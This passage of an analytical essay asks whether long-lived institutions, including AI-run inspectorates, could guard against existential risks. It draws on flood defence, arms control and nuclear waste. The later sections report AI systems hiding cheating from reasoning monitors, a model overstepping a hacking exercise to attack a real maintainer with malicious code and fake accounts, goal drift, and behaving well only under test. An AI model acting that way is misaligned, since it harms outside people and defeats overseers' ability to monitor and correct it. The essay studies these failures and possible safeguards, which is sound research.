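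The boards also still levy their own taxes, which should bring in €4.6 billion in 2026. The boards' association notes in *Waterschapsbelastingen 2026* that investment in water therefore doesn't have to compete with other public spending. A family that owns its home pays €511 on average, part of it for sewage treatment. Although the last flood disaster was 73 years ago, the boards have raised their planned revenue by 17% in two years, according to *Revenues water board levies; budget and actual* from CBS, the national statistics office.

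Dike strengthening in the Netherlands has been slow despite funding and legislation. In about ten years, the current programme has brought 230 kilometres of dike up to standard, out of 1,400 that need strengthening. Finishing by 2050 would require about 49 kilometres a year, roughly twice the pace so far. Costs are rising faster than inflation, and the ministry has put off a decision on further money until 2030, according to its replies to parliament (*antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*).

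The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management also plans to relax some of the standards. On one stretch of the island of Terschelling, the permitted chance of flooding would rise from 1 in 3,000 per year to 1 in 100. The ministry gives its reasons openly. New calculations by the research institute Deltares suggest that floods there would be less deadly and that more people could reach safety than officials had assumed. The limit on each person's risk of death stays the same. Still, relaxing a standard after seven quiet decades may resemble the drift that Rasmussen described, and NASA's managers also had technical reasons for accepting damaged seals. It therefore matters most whether the new assumptions about evacuation are correct, and officials can test those with a drill.

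Experience alone would not reveal a mistake in judging a dike's safety. A dike with a 1-in-300 chance of failing each year has a 78% chance of holding for 73 years, and one with a 1-in-3,000 chance has a 98% chance. Fewer and fewer people also remember the 1953 flood. The Los Angeles Times article *Dutch Vigilant as Old Enemy Threatens* (1993) described two long rows of graves on the harbour dike at Oude Tonge and quoted a potato merchant who was 13 when the flood came. Anyone who was 13 then is now in their late eighties.

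### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention had none of these supports. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed at once and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its weapons included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

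In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later moved to the United States and wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. If Alibek's account is right, the programme failed to follow its own safety rules while violating the international ban on biological weapons. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

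Mistrust also gave Soviet officials a reason to cheat. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek recalled that the officials assumed the Americans were lying, and no inspector could show them otherwise.

The convention still has no inspectorate. Member countries spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Members are supposed to send yearly reports about relevant laboratories, but nobody has the job of checking them. In *The Precipice*, Ord noted that the convention's annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

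The ban on chemical weapons shows how inspectors can help. Its organisation of about 500 staff confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles, but inspectors did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined. Biological weapons are even harder to police, because a vaccine factory can grow anthrax and a hidden vial can become a stockpile within weeks. The American objection is therefore strong for a small group working in secret, but weaker for a programme like Biopreparat, whose many large sites would have been hard to disguise from inspectors arriving at short notice.

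### Nuclear arms control

Mistrust between rivals can also keep protection going if a treaty lets each side check on the other. New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and together they carried out more than 300 inspections. Both armed forces wanted the information for their own purposes, so the inspections didn't depend on the public remembering the Cold War.

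The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the inspections stopped.

The treaty's expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, Donald Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. An informal promise would have left out the inspections anyway. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, and both countries keep spare warheads that they could load. Without inspectors, each has to allow for the possibility that the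 other is loading them.

Fear of nuclear war was rising when the inspections lapsed, so complacency does not explain this failure very well. The rivals' mistrust gave them a reason to inspect each other, but it also made them less willing to cooperate, including on inspections. Mutual inspection is therefore most likely to break down when people need it most. An inspectorate that belonged to neither country might last longer in a crisis, although it would still need permission to enter their bases.

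### Staying alert without a disaster to learn from

The Dutch built better defences after the 1953 flood, and NASA redesigned its boosters after the Challenger disaster. An institution that guards against existential catastrophe must learn without such a failure. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and a record of survival is a poor measure of risk. If institutions let the risk rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1% per century, humanity would still have a 97% chance of surviving the next three centuries, so survival would not reveal the change.

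Smaller disasters can provide some of the missing evidence. An accidental release that kills a hundred people may reveal a weakness that could one day kill billions. But the worst dangers may have different causes from the common ones. A year of working pumps, for example, revealed nothing about whether the sea dikes were high enough. Near misses are also ambiguous. Damaged O-rings on the space shuttle showed that the seals could fail, but each safe landing made the damage seem tolerable.

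A better substitute is to test the safeguards themselves. Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, so that screeners regularly see what they are looking for and supervisors can measure how many weapons the screeners miss. Similar tests are possible for pathogens. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies that make DNA, and 36 of them sent the material. The result was alarming, but the test cost little and harmed nobody, and the companies could correct the fault. Repeating such tests every year would keep safeguards near the top row of the earlier table.

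Testing can decay like any other precaution. Managers may make the tests easier or warn staff when to expect them, and a government may stop funding tests that find problems. An independent tester with its own source of money, like the water boards' taxes, would be harder to silence. People are less likely to neglect equipment that is useful every day, such as air filters, but this helps only if the same equipment protects against catastrophe. Dutch pumps, for example, were useful every day but were separate from the sea dikes.

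Even a very high standard of vigilance might not be enough over the longest periods. Dutch law limits one person's risk of drowning to 1 in 100,000 per year. An existential risk of that size would still be far too high for humanity to last a million years.

### Protection that needs no guardians

The people who manage nuclear waste have also had to plan for very long periods. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) reported that more than 100 of the department's 144 waste sites would need continuing care after the clean-up ended. Some materials need care for only several generations, but the most dangerous would need it for longer than any known civilisation has lasted, as Rosa (2006) points out in *Long-Term Stewardship and Risk Management*. Lehtonen (2014), in *Governing Long-Term Risks in Radioactive Waste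 Management*, gives a period of up to 100,000 years, more than 300 times as long as the average empire lasted.

Governments and international agencies therefore favour burying this waste deep underground. In Finland's repository, copper canisters surrounded by clay sit in rock about 430 metres down. The metal, the clay and the rock each slow the escape of radioactive material, and none of them needs staff, electricity or a budget. When designers show that a repository will be safe for 10,000 years, American rules do not let them count on guards or other active controls for more than 100 years after it closes.

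A passive barrier still takes decades of work to build. Successive US governments have started and abandoned plans for the most radioactive waste. Noema's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* describes how the Obama administration withdrew funding from the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in 2009. Mistakes can also happen while people are filling a repository. In 2014 a drum burst at a New Mexico repository for waste from weapons production because workers had packed the drum with the wrong kind of cat litter. The site did not accept waste again for about three years.

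Passive safety also conflicts with the freedom to change course. If later generations can easily retrieve the waste, they can correct a bad design or use the material as fuel, but someone must guard it. Sealing it in removes the need for guards but makes mistakes very expensive to correct.

Some existential risks allow partly passive protection.

| Danger | The most passive protection available | What would still need attention |
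|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Turning weapons material into reactor fuel | Remaining warheads, and plants that can make new material |
| Airborne pandemics | Buildings designed to let in plenty of fresh air | Fans, filters and lamps, and diseases that spread in other ways |
| Asteroid strikes | Communities that can already feed themselves without sunlight | Finding and deflecting large asteroids |
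| Deliberate release of an engineered pathogen | Little beyond clean air | Control of DNA supplies, and detection of new diseases |
| Misaligned AI | None known once people can build it | Control over every new system |

The United States and Russia have used the method in the first row. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to American power stations. Turning that fuel back into bombs would require enriching it again, which would take time and large plants. Unlike a promise to leave warheads in storage, this protection doesn't depend on continued goodwill.

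A passive barrier, such as a nuclear waste repository, does not remove the knowledge of how to enrich uranium, or the knowledge behind any other danger that people create deliberately. Rock can contain nuclear waste for 100,000 years largely because the waste, unlike an attacker, does not look for a way out. Passive barriers therefore work best against natural disasters and accidents. The risks that Ord considers largest would still need guardians who adapt as quickly as the danger changes.

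## Whether AI systems would keep an institution's purpose unchanged

AI systems might make unusually good guardians because they wouldn't retire, lose interest or forget past disasters. But to adapt to new dangers they would have to learn, and learning could change their aims. The strongest argument that institutions could last millions of years assumes AI systems whose aims stay fixed while their knowledge grows.

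Error correction can't guarantee that an AI system will keep an institution's purpose unchanged, because it protects only against faults in storage and calculation. Suppose an AI inspector enforcing a weapons ban learns that laboratories reveal more to inspectors they like. It starts to value good relations with the laboratories because those relations help it find weapons. A century later, it overlooks a violation to protect them. No computer has malfunctioned, and a backup of the inspector's memory would preserve the new aim.

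Engineers could stop an AI system's aims from drifting if they could keep them in a separate file that learning never changed. In their Forethought report, Finnveden and colleagues treat this as possible but don't rely on it. The values of AI systems may instead be spread across many habits and intuitions that new experience can alter, as human values seem to be.

An AI-run ban could lose its purpose in four ways. The AI enforcers could have the wrong aim from the start, or drift away from the right one as they learned. The terms of the ban could lose their meaning as the world changed. Copies of the same AI could also all make the same mistake because they share the same training.

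### Aims that are wrong from the start

Developers shape a system's aims by rewarding some behaviour in training and penalising other behaviour, and they don't always get what they intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for cheating on tasks accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of cheating fell by 61% over the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which means that silent cheating roughly quadrupled if the signs were accurate.

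This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product. But an institution that trained its inspectors this way might teach them to hide violations of the ban rather than prevent them.

A system can also recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

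Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks too strongly, but call their evidence indirect. An institution's AI judge could therefore understand its rule while enforcers built from the same model broke it.

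Newer models did better in a second test, which used 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better aims and how much from the models behaving well for a test.

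### Drift through learning

Researchers have started to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, while news stories and emails pushed it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum).

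When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters. When these models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, although their instructions still stated the right goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, most models invested new money correctly but kept unsuitable shares that the older model had bought. Similarly, new inspectors might check every new laboratory but leave their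 predecessors' improper exemptions in place.

These results show rapid progress, but on a very short timescale. Menon and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. Even if none of the ten runs drifted, the chance of drift per run could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The agents in both studies also didn't learn in the full sense, because their networks stayed the same and only the text in front of them grew. Agents that carry memories from one task to the next are a closer match for a long-serving inspector. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), unsafe behaviour appeared only when the models could draw on records of past successes and failures. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how such behaviour could spread. An agent that gains from breaking a rule remembers the gain and breaks the rule more often, and other agents copy it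 until this is normal. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals in a similar way, but software agents could share their experience much faster.

Memories can also change when an agent summarises them to save space, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. An instruction to refuse permission until two inspectors have visited might become a note that two inspectors normally visit, and later a note that visits are normal. Each summary might look reasonable, and error correction would not prevent the change because it would preserve each new version exactly.

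### When the rule's terms lose their meaning

A system could keep its aim and still fail, because the aim depends on concepts that may stop fitting the world. Suppose a ban written in 2060 forbids any weapon that could kill most human beings. By the year 5000, most people might live as software. A judge from 2060 would have to decide whether they were human beings, and so whether a computer virus that could delete them was a banned weapon. In an extreme case, called an ontological crisis, a system's goal refers to things that no longer exist in its picture of the world. Finnveden and colleagues think shifting concepts could be an especially difficult source of drift.

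Nobody can test this over centuries, but *GLOVE* (2026) describes a small-scale analogy. Agents learned to use a simulated online shop, and the researchers then changed what some of its features meant without changing how they looked. The agents' memories were intact but out of date, and one memory system's score fell by 18.8%. After a more visible change, agents that checked their memories against actual results recovered to about 90% success, compared with 20% for that memory system.

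This remedy depends on feedback. A shopping agent soon finds out that it has bought the wrong thing, but an inspector who misclassified a weapon might not find out until somebody used it. No method based on experience can detect a change in the world that doesn't affect anything the agent observes. Even with feedback, current agents adapt poorly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that run continuously, cites a test in which agents averaged well under 40% at keeping their memories up to date with a changing world.

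### Errors that every copy shares

Voting among copies works well if they make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent judges, each right only 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions,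 but there was no way to tell from the vote which one to trust.

A simple model shows how little correlation is enough to spoil a vote. Suppose each copy of a judge errs in 1% of cases. In a fraction ρ of cases, all the copies reason alike, so they are either all right or all wrong. In the rest, they err independently. The correlation between any two copies' errors is then ρ, and the chance of a wrong majority is:

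ρ × 0.01 + (1 − ρ) × (the chance of a wrong majority among independent copies)

Extra copies shrink only the second term.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong majority, 5 copies | Wrong majority, 9 copies | Wrong rulings by 9 copies in a million years, at one ruling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 82 million | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
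| 0.77 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 130 | 7,700 |

The last row is only a rough illustration, because the forecasting study measured the size of errors rather than whether rulings were right or wrong. Copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike than models from three companies. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tended to be more strongly correlated.

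Shared errors can also all favour a convenient conclusion, and a vote can't cancel them out when they do. The software project that Mythos 5 attacked contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI system, although human programmers also use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid arguments like this in the answers of every model they questioned. The arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable.

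### What each remedy would fix

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards besides voting. The table shows which failures each could address. It also covers two other possible measures, long testing before use and judges trained separately.

| Remedy | Wrong aim from the start | Drift through learning | Terms that lose their meaning | Errors shared by every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among copies | No | Only if it is random | No | No |
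| Resets to an earlier state | No | Yes, if the records are sound | No | No |
| Checks by less experienced copies | Only if the checkers have a better aim | Yes | Partly | No |
| Avoiding unsettling questions | No | Yes, for the questions avoided | Only by postponing them | Only if those questions cause the error |
| Long testing before use | Yes, if the tests reveal it | Partly | No | Partly |
| Judges trained separately | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if their errors really differ |

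Resets are the strongest remedy for drift. If the institution restored its AI inspectors to a tested state every morning, engineers would need to know only how the inspectors behave over one day rather than three centuries. But a reset also restores any fault that was there from the start, and the inspectors would have to rely on their predecessors' records, which could pass drift on to them. Inspectors restored to an older state would also know less about the present world and need more briefing. Finnveden and colleagues add that resetting AI systems could seriously wrong them if their interests matter morally.

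The study of Mythos 5 gives some support for checks by less experienced copies. When given enough evidence, the model condemned an attack it would otherwise have carried out, so a second copy able to block the attack might have prevented it. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, so a copy that had done less of the work might have judged better. But without the added evidence, a copy would often have approved the attack even when questioned about it.

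An argument that corrupts an inspector could also corrupt its checkers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest the checkers could monitor selected parts of the inspector's internal workings, and so notice a change of goal without hearing the argument that caused it. Google's training run suggests this monitoring could fail if training ever penalised what the checkers were reading.

If a question repeatedly made the copies disagree, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from the copies. This might work for an abstract puzzle in ethics, but not for questions that the ban raises. Inspectors who refused to think about a new branch of physics couldn't tell whether it made a new weapon possible.

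Training judges separately, with different data and methods, is the most direct way to reduce shared errors, but it could also make the judges disagree about what the ban means. Finnveden and colleagues worry that AI systems with slightly different values might come into conflict, and for complex goals they lean towards having one central source interpret the rule. That would keep enforcement consistent, but any error in the central source would spread to every system that relies on it. They suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts, which helps only if the interpreters don't all miss the same errors.

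### How much present faults matter

One view is that these faults are weak evidence of what a patient institution could build. AI companies compete to sell systems that finish difficult tasks, and if Järviniemi and colleagues are right, pressure to finish tasks helped cause Mythos 5's behaviour. A dominant institution would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could use the slow and thorough methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Measured goal drift also fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 despite competitive pressure, which suggests that present systems are far from the limit of what is possible.

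The opposing view is that AI systems are many orders of magnitude less reliable than they would need to be. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its fatal failure rate can be no more than about 1 in 10 million per year. Suppose an AI enforcer faced one serious temptation a year and gave in 0.3% of the time, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated exercises. If every lapse were fatal, the failure rate would be nearly 30,000 times too high.

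That comparison is too pessimistic about institutions with several safeguards. If three independent enforcers each failed in 0.3% of years, they would all fail together about once in 37 million years, which is good enough. But if one failure in a thousand came from a fault that all three shared, they would fail together about once in 330,000 years, roughly 30 times too often. Making the enforcers fail independently may therefore matter more than making each one nearly perfect. The evidence on independence is much less encouraging than the evidence on goal drift.

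Somebody would also have to build AGI and establish the institution before it could spend centuries on its designs. The AI systems available then would probably be products of the race to build AGI. They would help to design and test their successors, and could pass on their own faults.

### What tests over years could establish about millennia

A single failure in a short test is enough to show that a system isn't reliable, but success is much harder to interpret. If one system ran for ten years without drifting, this would rule out only an annual chance of drift above about 26%.

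Software makes much larger tests possible. Three million copies running for ten years would provide 30 million years of operation, about 600 times the combined lifespan of Ciliberti's empires. If none failed, engineers could rule out an annual failure rate above about 1 in 10 million, provided that failures were independent and the rate never changed.

Both assumptions are doubtful. If a fault appears only in a situation that none of the tests includes, testing three million copies won't reveal it any more than testing one would. Drift could also build up slowly, so a system that changed only after 300 years of learning would pass every ten-year test. Engineers could run the copies a hundred times faster to give each a thousand years of experience in a decade, but only in a world imagined by people of this century, without the inventions and arguments of later ones.

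Daily resets would remove much of the uncertainty about slow drift. A million years would then consist of about 365 million separate days, and engineers could test that many days in advance. They could become very confident about how the system handled familiar situations, but they would still have to guess how often new ones would arise and how it would respond. If the institution halted technological progress, new situations would be rarer, and engineers could use the tests to predict the system's behaviour in the distant future more reliably. Otherwise, the tests would gradually go out of date, and the institution would have to repeat them with every major change.
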